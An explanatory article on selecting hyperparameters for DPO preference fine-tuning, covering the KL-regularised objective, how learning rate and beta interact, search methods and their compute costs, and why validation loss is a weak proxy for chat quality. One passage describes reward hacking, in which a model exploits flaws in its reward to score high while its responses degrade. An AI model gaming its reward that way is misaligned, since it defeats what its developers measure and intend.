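# Choosing hyperparameters for preference-based fine-tuning without repeated training runs

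## What is chosen when a model is fine-tuned on preferences?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, to make the model more likely to produce responses like the better ones. Like any training, it requires some values to be set before the run starts, such as the size of each update or the penalty for drifting away from the starting point. These values are hyperparameters, and a complete set of them is a configuration. The usual way to choose a configuration is to train a model under each candidate and keep the best, so comparing twelve candidates requires twelve training runs. The alternative is to use a proxy, a measurement that takes little compute and predicts how a configuration will perform after full training. Whether a proxy can work depends on what the hyperparameter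 being chosen does during training.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining on a large body of text yields a model that can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts and good responses to them. The SFT model usually becomes the reference model, which is the starting point for preference training and the baseline for measuring all later changes to the model.

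Good demonstrations take a lot of work to write, and judging which of two responses is better takes less. In the procedure that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes as standard, the SFT model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and its two marked responses form a preference pair.

A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring rule. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Its training rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

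$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the judge prefers it 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible under this formula. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a single score means little without the score of another response to the same prompt.

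In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored well.

### The objective and its exact solution

Maximising the reward alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it saw in training. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model:

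$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the expectation runs over prompts and $\pi$'s responses to them. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and it is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient $\beta$ is the regularisation strength, the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

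If $\pi$ could be any distribution at all, the problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives 80% probability to the worse one and 20% to the better one, whose reward is one unit higher. With $\beta = 10$, the better response's probability rises from 20% to 22%. With $\beta = 1$ it rises to 40%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ to 99.98%.

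At $\beta = 1$ the worse response is still the more probable one, even though the reward is exactly right and the optimisation is perfect. The better response becomes more probable only when $\beta$ drops below about 0.72. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in general, the optimum keeps the reference model's biases wherever the reward difference divided by $\beta$ is too small to outweigh them.

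Nobody can evaluate the formula directly for a real model, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets there by rearranging the formula. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

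and since the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to preference pairs without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

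In this loss, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as above, and the expectation is an average over the preference pairs. The margin $\Delta$ measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. It starts at zero because the model starts as a copy of the reference.

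### Optimiser, objective and data

The hyperparameters of such a run fall into three groups.

Optimiser settings control how the weights change during training. The learning rate scales every update, the batch size is the number of pairs averaged over in each update, and the number of epochs is the number of passes through the data. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, for example, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained each main run for one epoch in batches of 128 pairs, or roughly 2,000 updates. They kept those values fixed and varied the learning rate and $\beta$. Optimiser settings do not appear in the formula for the optimum, but they determine how close a finite run gets to it.

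Settings in the objective change the optimum itself. DPO's main setting is $\beta$, but other objectives have more. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) proposed as a simpler relative of DPO, also has a target margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. In their experiments, raising that margin at first improved response quality and then harmed it. $\beta$ can also mean different things in different objectives. Meng and colleagues recommend a value between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, while Mahadik and colleagues searched mostly between 0.01 and 0.04 for DPO. SimPO's loss uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model, so its $\beta$ only scales a difference in reward and does not keep the model close to a reference.

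Data-generation settings determine which pairs the model is trained on. For some of their runs, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the SFT model at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature sets how randomly each token is chosen), scored them with a separate preference model, and kept the highest and lowest as the pair. Each of these choices is adjustable, and they report that a stronger scoring model gave significantly better results. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds steering strength, the amount by which its method shifts the model's internal activations to produce a deliberately better and a deliberately worse response.

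A shortcut for one group of choices may be useless for another. The formula for the optimum gives the theoretical effect of changing $\beta$, but no such formula exists for the learning rate. A reward model can score responses from two data-generation methods before any training, but comparing two learning rates this way requires starting training with each.

### Too high, too low, and the two together

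A $\beta$ that is too large keeps the model close to the reference, so the preference data have little effect. A $\beta$ that is too small can lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward to get high scores while its responses become less coherent or relevant. If the extra unit of reward in the two-response example were a reward model error, $\beta = 0.1$ would put nearly all the probability on the overrated response. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early summarisation experiment in which human raters found that summaries improved as the model moved away from its SFT starting point, then got worse as it moved further. DPO has no explicit reward model to exploit, but small values of $\beta$ are still risky. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) found that lower values raised performance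 but also made it vary more from run to run, and settled on 0.05 as a compromise.

The learning rate works in the opposite direction. If it is too low, the model barely changes by the end of the run, and if it is too high, the updates damage abilities the model already had. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports that the standard learning rate for ORPO, a related objective, significantly degraded performance on mathematical reasoning. Bad values can leave a model worse than the SFT model it started from, as happened with the worst configurations tested by Mahadik and colleagues.

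A high learning rate and a low $\beta$ both tend to move the model further. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a joint sweep on a molecule-editing task in which raising the learning rate led to larger edits and larger gains in the desired properties, while raising $\beta$ led to more conservative edits.

The two settings interact because of the slope of the DPO loss. Its derivative with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The $\beta$ inside $\sigma$ determines how large the margin must be before a pair has little effect on training. The $\sigma$ factor starts at one half and falls to one tenth once $\beta\Delta$ reaches about 2.2, which means a margin of 22 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 220 when $\beta = 0.01$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the margin grow much further before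 this factor shrinks, but the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far it grows in a given run. If the run is short and its steps are small, two quite different values of $\beta$ can produce nearly the same model.

The other $\beta$ multiplies the whole gradient, so under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) halving $\beta$ also halves the step. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with SGD at a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence per token rose from 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$ to 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, as the usual reading predicts. At still smaller values, the model barely moved from the reference because the gradients had become too weak.

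Most practitioners will not encounter that dead zone. AdamW, the optimiser that Mahadik and colleagues used, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor multiplying the gradient cancels out. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation fails only when the factor is around $10^{-5}$ or lower early in training, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. The interaction through the saturating factor remains under AdamW.

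It is easy to misjudge from scores alone whether a larger $\beta$ makes updates more or less aggressive. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) attributes a slight loss of accuracy at larger $\beta$ to "overly aggressive updates", although a larger $\beta$ is usually understood to restrain updates. The differences in that sweep were modest, and accuracy does not show how far a model has moved.

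The loss depends on $\beta$ and the margin only through their product, so a large $\beta$ with a small margin gives the same loss as a small $\beta$ with a large margin. Kruzhilov trained one model with $\beta = 0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.001, and another with twice the $\beta$ and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

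Tuning one hyperparameter at a time is therefore risky. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a two-stage search that tries seven values of $\beta$ at one fixed learning rate, keeps the best two settings, and only then varies the learning rate. This saves many runs, but the first stage can discard a $\beta$ that would have performed best at another learning rate.

### Grading a proxy

A proxy puts the candidates in an order, and full training puts them in another. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, says how well the two orders agree. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For $n$ candidates without ties,

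$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$.

Normalised regret looks only at the configuration that the proxy puts first. Mahadik and colleagues define it as

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the configuration picked}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}},$$

with all scores taken after full training, so that picking the best candidate gives 0 and picking the worst gives 1.

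The two measures can disagree badly. Take four invented configurations and two invented proxies:

| Configuration | Score after full training | True rank | Rank by proxy P | Rank by proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 45 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 42 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Proxy P swaps only the top two configurations, so its rank correlation is 0.8. But it picks B, which gives a regret of (60 − 45)/(60 − 40) = 0.75, worse than the average of 0.66 from choosing a configuration at random. Proxy Q misorders the lower ranks and has a correlation of only 0.2, but its regret is zero because it ranks the best configuration first.

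With only four candidates, the correlation is also a weak test, because one in six random orderings would reach 0.8 or better. The regret doesn't show how large the differences between scores are, since it would still be 0.75 if all four scores lay within a fifth of a point of each other.

Which measure matters more depends on how the proxy is used. If its first choice will be used for the only full training run, regret matters more. Mahadik and colleagues warn that positive rank agreement between model sizes did not guarantee low regret when they carried a configuration from one size to another. If the proxy is used only to make a shortlist, P is good enough, because training its top two configurations will find A.

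## What does it cost to search by training every candidate?

A proxy is worth using only if it takes much less compute than the search it replaces. The simplest such search is a grid, which tries every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) give the number of runs as the product of the number of values for each hyperparameter, which is $k^d$ for $d$ hyperparameters with $k$ values each. Four learning rates and four values of $\beta$ make 16 runs. Adding four batch sizes makes 64, and adding four values of one more setting makes 256.

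### How practitioners keep grids small

Few groups train grids of that size. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) searched over learning rate, batch size and $\beta$ for DPO on three classes of model, with grids of 48, 32 and 4 combinations. The smallest grid included only one value of $\beta$. The largest model, Llama 2 7B, also trained for one epoch instead of five because compute was limited.

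Objectives with more settings require similar cuts. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO sweep covers three values of $\beta$ per model. The SimPO sweep also covers five target margins, which makes 15 combinations. N-SimPO, a variant with a further coefficient, is swept over four coefficient values and four margins, with $\beta$ fixed at one value per model. This makes 16 combinations, compared with 48 if the sweep had included three values of $\beta$. Each sweep uses only one learning rate per model.

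*Pre-DPO* saves runs in a different way, by searching in two stages. For DPO, this takes seven runs in the first stage and eight in the second, 15 in all, while a full grid over the same values would take 35. For SimPO, it takes 20 runs instead of 60.

Many practitioners start from someone else's settings. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates in pilot runs, both spaced by factors of ten, and settled on the pair that earlier work had recommended. Steps that wide can miss better values in between. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) describes preference optimisation as extremely sensitive to the learning rate and searches eight values between $1\times10^{-6}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$, a range narrower than a single step in those pilots.

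### Random draws

Random search draws each configuration independently from the same ranges. It has an advantage over a grid because hyperparameters rarely matter equally. Suppose we tune two hyperparameters, but the score depends almost entirely on one of them, the learning rate. A 3×3 grid would use nine runs to test only three learning rates, while nine random draws would test nine.

Bergstra and Bengio call this low effective dimensionality. Someone who knew in advance which hyperparameters mattered could design a grid around them, but Bergstra and Bengio found the important ones changed between datasets, even with the same learning algorithm. In their experiments on small neural networks, random search found models at least as good as a grid's in a small fraction of the computing time. They also compared it with a careful mix of manual and grid search over 32 hyperparameters of deep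 belief networks, an older kind of neural network. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one.

This advantage is weaker for plain DPO. Most DPO searches vary two hyperparameters, and Bergstra and Bengio consider grids reliable in one or two dimensions, where random search is slightly less efficient. The learning rate and $\beta$ also both affect the result, so a run that repeats a learning rate with a new $\beta$ still provides information. Random search makes more sense once the search also includes a target margin, batch size or data-generation settings. With random search, the practitioner can also ignore a crashed run or add a few more runs without spoiling the design.

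The chance that a random search includes a good configuration is easy to calculate. Call a configuration good if it belongs to the best 5% of the search space. One draw misses that group with probability 0.95, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability $0.95^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one good configuration}) = 1 - 0.95^k.$$

With 60 random draws, the chance of including at least one of the best 5% of configurations is 95.4%. With 16 draws, the size of a 4×4 grid, it is 56%. These chances are the same whether the search covers two hyperparameters or twenty. A looser target needs far fewer draws: 29 give a 95% chance of including one of the best 10%, and 14 give the same chance for the best 20%.

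However, the best 5% of a badly chosen range may still be poor, and even in a sensible range the formula does not say how far the best 5% falls short of the optimum. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, work out that distance from the shape of the loss. Close to the best configuration, the loss rises roughly like a quadratic bowl. If $g$ is the gap between a configuration's loss and the best possible loss, the probability that one random draw lands within that gap is proportional to

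$$g^{\,d_*/2},$$

where $d_*$ is the effective number of hyperparameters, the number of independent directions in which the loss changes. It follows that halving the gap takes about $2^{d_*/2}$ times as many runs. That means twice as many if two hyperparameters matter and four times as many if four do.

Lourie and colleagues checked their theory by training 1,024 configurations in each of three settings: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. The theoretical curve fitted the results closely in all three, over a region covering a third to a half of the search space. None of these settings involved preference training, so applying the result to DPO is an extrapolation.

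Random seeds complicate the search further. A seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the order of the data, so training the same configuration with another seed gives a somewhat different score. Lourie and colleagues retrained selected image-classifier configurations 128 times each and found that the spread between seeds stayed about constant near the optimum. The differences between configurations shrink there, so a search eventually starts to pick configurations that scored well because of their seed.

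Small searches may be far from that point. *Quasi-random search*, a page in Google's tuning guide, describes 100 trials of an image classifier and simulates smaller searches by resampling those trials. The best result varied much more between searches of 6 trials than between searches of 20. Even with 20 trials, the difference between lucky and unlucky searches was probably larger than the variation from retraining, which was around 0.1 percentage points on an error rate of about 23%.

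### GPU-hours for one model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report what a single DPO run takes. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and each run took 5 hours on 6 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, or 30 GPU-hours. They copied the learning rate and $\beta$ from the recipe for another model, OLMo 3, so they did not pay for a search. At 30 GPU-hours per run, some searches would have cost:

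| Search | Runs | GPU-hours | Days on the same six GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 1 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 4×4 grid | 16 | 480 | 3.3 |
| 4×4 grid, three seeds each | 48 | 1,440 | 10 |
| 60 random configurations | 60 | 1,800 | 12.5 |
| 4×4×4 grid | 64 | 1,920 | 13.3 |

These figures cover training but not evaluation. One run took only 30 GPU-hours because Tice and colleagues cut the maximum length of a training example from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, which kept 87% of the responses complete and made training nine times faster. At the original length, one run would have taken about 270 GPU-hours and a 4×4 grid about 4,300.

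Whether 1,440 GPU-hours is a lot depends on how much other training a group does. Tice and colleagues put training one of their models from scratch at about 20,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an earlier type of chip, so the grid with three seeds would add only about 7% in hours. A group that downloads an open model and does only preference training would use 48 times as many GPU-hours as it would for a single run. Each starting model also needs its own search. Tice and colleagues had four main ones, which differed in their pretraining data, and running a separate 4×4 grid for each would have taken 1,920 GPU-hours in total.

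### A search of 142 runs

Mahadik and colleagues ran searches like these in full and published the results. They used five models from the open Qwen3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They trained each model with SFT and then with DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs.

The researchers ran every model through the same 3×3 core grid, with learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They added more configurations for each Qwen3 size where the results looked promising, then repeated the core grid for the Qwen3 models on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, with 60,000 pairs. The configurations listed in their appendix total 142, each trained with only one seed.

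| Models and data | Runs | Training (H100 GPU-hours) | Evaluation (H100 GPU-hours) | Training per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10 | 234 | 410 | 23 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10 | 315 | 356 | 32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18 | 1,787 | 723 | 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15 | 1,578 | 500 | 105 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17 | 2,809 | 614 | 165 |
| Three Llama models | 27 | 1,224 | 338 | 45 |
| Five Qwen3 models, UltraFeedback | 45 | 507 | 454 | 11 |
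| All | 142 | 8,454 | 3,395 | 60 |

(The last column is the training total divided by the number of runs.)

The totals exclude SFT and runs that crashed or were cancelled, so actual compute use was higher. Running three seeds per configuration would have raised training alone to about 25,000 GPU-hours.

Evaluation made up 29% of the total, and it exceeded training for the two smallest Qwen3 models. Mahadik and colleagues tested each model on eleven benchmarks, including four in which another language model judges chat responses. They used two judges and also scored checkpoints saved during training, so an ordinary search would need less evaluation. But a proxy that shortens training and still requires the full set of benchmarks for each candidate would save less overall than the reduction in training time suggests, especially with small models.

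Using a smaller model doesn't always save much training time. A run of the 4B model took almost as many GPU-hours as a run of the 8B model, and over three times as many as a run of the 1.7B model.

The choice of configuration made a large difference. Among 16 configurations of the 4B model, the best and the worst were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale for head-to-head contests, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 295-point lead means a judge would prefer the better model's response about 84.5% of the time.

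DPO's whole improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, which corresponds to 73.3%. Some configurations scored below the SFT model, so a practitioner who happened to choose one of them would have used a training run to make the model worse. These configurations used plausible values. The 16 configurations covered learning rates from $1\times10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$ and $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.08, only an eightfold range for each.

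Some of the 295-point gap between the highest and lowest of the 16 scores must be luck, because each configuration was run with only one seed and the extreme scores are likely to come from unusually good or bad runs. These data can't show how much, but noise seems unlikely to account for most of the gap, which is much larger than the benefit of DPO itself. Repeating the two extreme configurations would settle this, at under 100 GPU-hours per run.

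Even this 4×4 grid missed the best configuration. By the average of the four chat benchmarks, the best configuration for the 4B model was one of two extras that the researchers tried outside the grid. Its learning rate was $4\times10^{-7}$, less than half the grid's lowest value. This was also the lowest learning rate they tried for that model, so the true optimum could lie lower. The best $\beta$ was at the edge of its range too. By the average of all eleven benchmarks, the smallest value, 0.01, scored highest at every Qwen3 size on the main dataset. Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range whenever the best value lies at its edge. For the 4B model, each extra configuration takes about 100 GPU-hours.

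### Search methods that use earlier results

Grid and random search choose their candidates without using any scores. Adaptive methods use the scores so far to choose the next candidates, to set how long each one trains, or both. Mahadik and colleagues compared four adaptive methods with random search.

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) starts with a few completed runs and divides them into a better group and a worse group. It estimates how densely each group fills the search space, then proposes a configuration where good runs are common relative to bad ones. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011), which introduced TPE, reports that random search was unreliable for tuning deep belief networks and that sequential methods got significantly better results.

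Conformalised quantile regression (CQR) also works from completed runs. It predicts a range of plausible scores for each untried configuration, adjusts those ranges to reflect its prediction errors, and chooses what to train next based on both the expected score and the uncertainty.

The asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA) saves compute by stopping runs early. Many candidates start training, and at set points only about the better half continue. ASHA decides which ones continue without waiting for every candidate to reach the set point. In this comparison, the set points were steps 400, 800 and 1,600 of a run of 2,031 steps.

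BOHB, short for Bayesian optimisation with Hyperband, combines the two approaches. It proposes candidates using a model fitted to earlier results, and it stops the weak ones early, as ASHA does. Both ASHA and BOHB depend on early scores being a fair guide to final ones, which isn't guaranteed.

Mahadik and colleagues compared the search methods in simulation, without training new models. They interpolated between the logged results of the main Qwen3 runs to estimate the score for any learning rate and $\beta$ that a method tried within the measured range. To check that the conclusions didn't depend on how they interpolated, they used four approaches: a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface through the results, and three schemes that use the one, three or five nearest measured configurations.

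Each simulated search ran two trials at a time. The larger budget lasted as long as eight full training runs, which allowed 16 full runs in total, the same number as a 4×4 grid. The researchers repeated every search with 25 seeds and averaged the results over the five model sizes. The table shows how much better the chosen configuration was than the one from random search. An asterisk marks a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero.

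| Interpolation | Random search score | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 1.07 | +0.05* | +0.08* | +0.08* | +0.10* |
| Nearest configuration | 1.22 | +0.04 | +0.09* | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Three nearest | 1.07 | +0.06* | +0.11* | +0.04* | +0.05* |
| Five nearest | 0.95 | +0.09* | +0.16* | +0.02 | +0.06* |

Each score is the number of standard deviations a configuration is above its grid's average, averaged over the four chat benchmarks. Random search already ends up about one standard deviation above average, and the best adaptive method adds another 0.09 to 0.16. CQR was the only method with a clear gain under all four kinds of interpolation.

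The gains varied widely by model size, which the averages don't show. With the Gaussian process, ASHA gained 0.29 at 14B and nothing at 8B, while CQR gained 0.20 at 8B and had no conclusive gain at 14B. At 1.7B, no method gained more than 0.02. A practitioner couldn't use these results to predict which method suits a new model.

Even these modest gains warrant caution. The 25 seeds capture random variation in the search but not in training, because every simulated run draws on the same logged scores. At the two smallest sizes, the interpolation uses only ten measured configurations. The budgets also count only training time, which favours ASHA and BOHB because using them in practice would require running the chat benchmarks at each point where they stop weak candidates.

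The comparison gave random search the same budget as the other methods. Google's guide mentions a stronger baseline, random search with twice the budget, and credits Ben Recht and Kevin Jamieson with pointing out how strong it is. An adaptive method that can't beat this baseline saves less than half the runs.

Before building the grids, Mahadik and colleagues ran one adaptive search with real training, using TPE to choose 20 configurations for each Qwen3 size. They sought the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, which turned out to be a poor guide to chat quality, so the search cannot confirm the simulated gains.

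Under the smaller budget, no method differed detectably from random search. That budget was the length of one full run and allowed about two runs in total. CQR begins with five random trials, so time generally ran out before any method had enough results to adapt its search. A practitioner who has time for only two full runs gains nothing from a more sophisticated search algorithm.

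## By what measure is one setting better than another?

Grid, random and adaptive search all need a score to rank the configurations they train, and a proxy has to predict some particular measure of the finished model. Of the measures in common use, validation loss takes the least compute. It is the training loss computed on preference pairs held back from training. Computing it requires only the probabilities that the model gives to responses already in the dataset, without generating new responses or using a judge. But it still requires a trained model for every candidate, so it only reduces the work of evaluation.

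### Validation loss

Mahadik and colleagues checked whether the configuration with the lowest validation loss also did well by other measures. They computed the loss on 1,300 held-out pairs after each DPO run, then compared it with scores on the four chat benchmarks and the seven static ones, which have fixed answers or rules and cover subjects such as school mathematics, science and common sense.

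Averaged over the five Qwen3 sizes, the configuration with the lowest loss had a normalised regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven combined. If scores were spread evenly between the best and the worst, picking at random would give 0.50 on average. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest loss had the worst chat score. Pooled across sizes, the rank correlation between low loss and high scores was 0.10 for the static benchmarks, 0.18 for chat and 0.14 for all eleven.

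This failure arises partly because the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, so $\beta$ affects the score directly as well as through training. If a finished model has a margin $\Delta$ of 20 on a held-out pair, its loss is 0.60 when computed with $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.37 with $\beta = 0.04$, even though the model hasn't changed. On a pair with a margin of −20, the same change in $\beta$ raises the loss from 0.80 to 1.17.

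A larger $\beta$ magnifies both positive and negative margins, so the average loss can move either way. If 80% of the pairs have a margin of 20 and the rest have −20, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.04 lowers the average loss from 0.64 to 0.53. If only 60% have the positive margin, the same change raises the loss from 0.68 to 0.69. Differences in loss between two values of $\beta$ therefore reflect both changes in the model and changes in how the loss scales the margins.

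One remedy is to compare only configurations with the same $\beta$, which Mahadik and colleagues tried by ranking the learning rates within each $\beta$ and pooling the ranks. They also tried reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which $\Delta$ is positive, taken from the training logs. For a given model, $\beta$ can't affect that share, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the average of all eleven benchmarks.

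| Qwen3 size | Low loss, all configurations | Low loss, within each β | Reward accuracy, within each β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Holding $\beta$ fixed helps a lot at 14B but makes things worse at 0.6B. As a measure, reward accuracy is almost perfect for the two smallest models and useless or misleading for the others. Most of the comparisons within one $\beta$ involve only three to five learning rates, so the individual figures are rough. Still, a practitioner with a new model couldn't tell from them which measure to trust, and a measure that works only within one $\beta$ can't be used to choose $\beta$.

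Even at a fixed $\beta$, the loss may be a poor guide to quality, because it measures how far the model has moved from its reference on existing responses, while users see what the model generates. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 3 higher than for the chosen one. Training narrows the gap to 1, so the margin $\Delta$ is 2. With $\beta = 1$, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability. In one of the paper's DPO runs on an 8B Llama model, the chosen response was more probable than the rejected one on only 55.9% of the evaluation pairs after training.

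Yuan and colleagues selected configurations by lowest validation loss. For each method they reproduced, they tried two learning rates and two values of $\beta$. For DPO and similar objectives, the $\beta$ values were 0.01 and 0.1, so the losses they compared were on different scales. If this led them to choose poor settings for some methods, their comparison of methods partly reflects how well each was tuned.

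*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also relies on the loss, using evaluation loss as its "metric for best model" during a hyperparameter search. As a useful precaution, it reserves 1,000 of its 2,573 validation pairs for ranking the finished configurations, so that the pairs used to monitor training play no part in the ranking.

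Validation loss predicts performance on static benchmarks better than it predicts performance on chat. Mahadik and colleagues ran a preliminary TPE search for the lowest loss. The configurations it found had a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks, where they ranked first at 4B and 14B. On chat, their mean regret was 0.39, and the 1.7B configuration ranked 16th out of 18. Rank correlations were also higher for static benchmarks (0.67) than for chat (0.16).

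These runs started from differently trained SFT models and allowed $\beta$ values up to 1, so their regrets aren't directly comparable with those from the grids. The static results may be better because a wider search includes more plainly bad configurations, which are easier to tell apart. If so, validation loss could still be useful for discarding bad regions of the search space, but that needs its own test.

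### Which benchmarks agree

If a model is tuned for a single task, the right measure is usually clear. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* tunes a model to detect paraphrases, using the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one. Results on held-out examples of that task are adequate for choosing a configuration. A general assistant has no single task, so which configuration scores best can depend on the choice of benchmarks.

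Mahadik and colleagues measured how closely the benchmarks agree by ranking each model's configurations on every benchmark and correlating the rankings. The table gives the mean correlation over the six pairs of chat benchmarks and the 21 pairs of static ones. The last column shows how well two judge models agreed on the average chat score.

| Qwen3 size | Agreement among chat benchmarks | Agreement among static benchmarks | Agreement between two judges |
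|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

Every pair of chat benchmarks agreed to some extent at every size. Agreement between static benchmarks averaged near zero, but some pairs agreed strongly and others disagreed strongly. The researchers chose the static benchmarks to cover different abilities, and a configuration that does well on one ability can do badly on another. Tuning on a single static benchmark therefore means tuning for that ability, and it may harm others.

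The pattern mostly held for the same models trained on UltraFeedback. The chat benchmarks again agreed more than the static ones at every size, although the gap at 8B was small (0.57 against 0.53).

For the 4B model, the best configuration on static benchmarks had a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, five times the $4\times10^{-7}$ that was best on chat. Both had $\beta = 0.01$. At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for static benchmarks was ten times the best for chat. Averaging all the benchmarks doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the average depends on how many of each kind it includes. Seven of the eleven benchmarks are static, and the 4B configuration with the best plain average is also the best on static benchmarks. When Mahadik and colleagues weighted the two groups equally, the best configuration had a learning rate of $1\times10^{-6}$.

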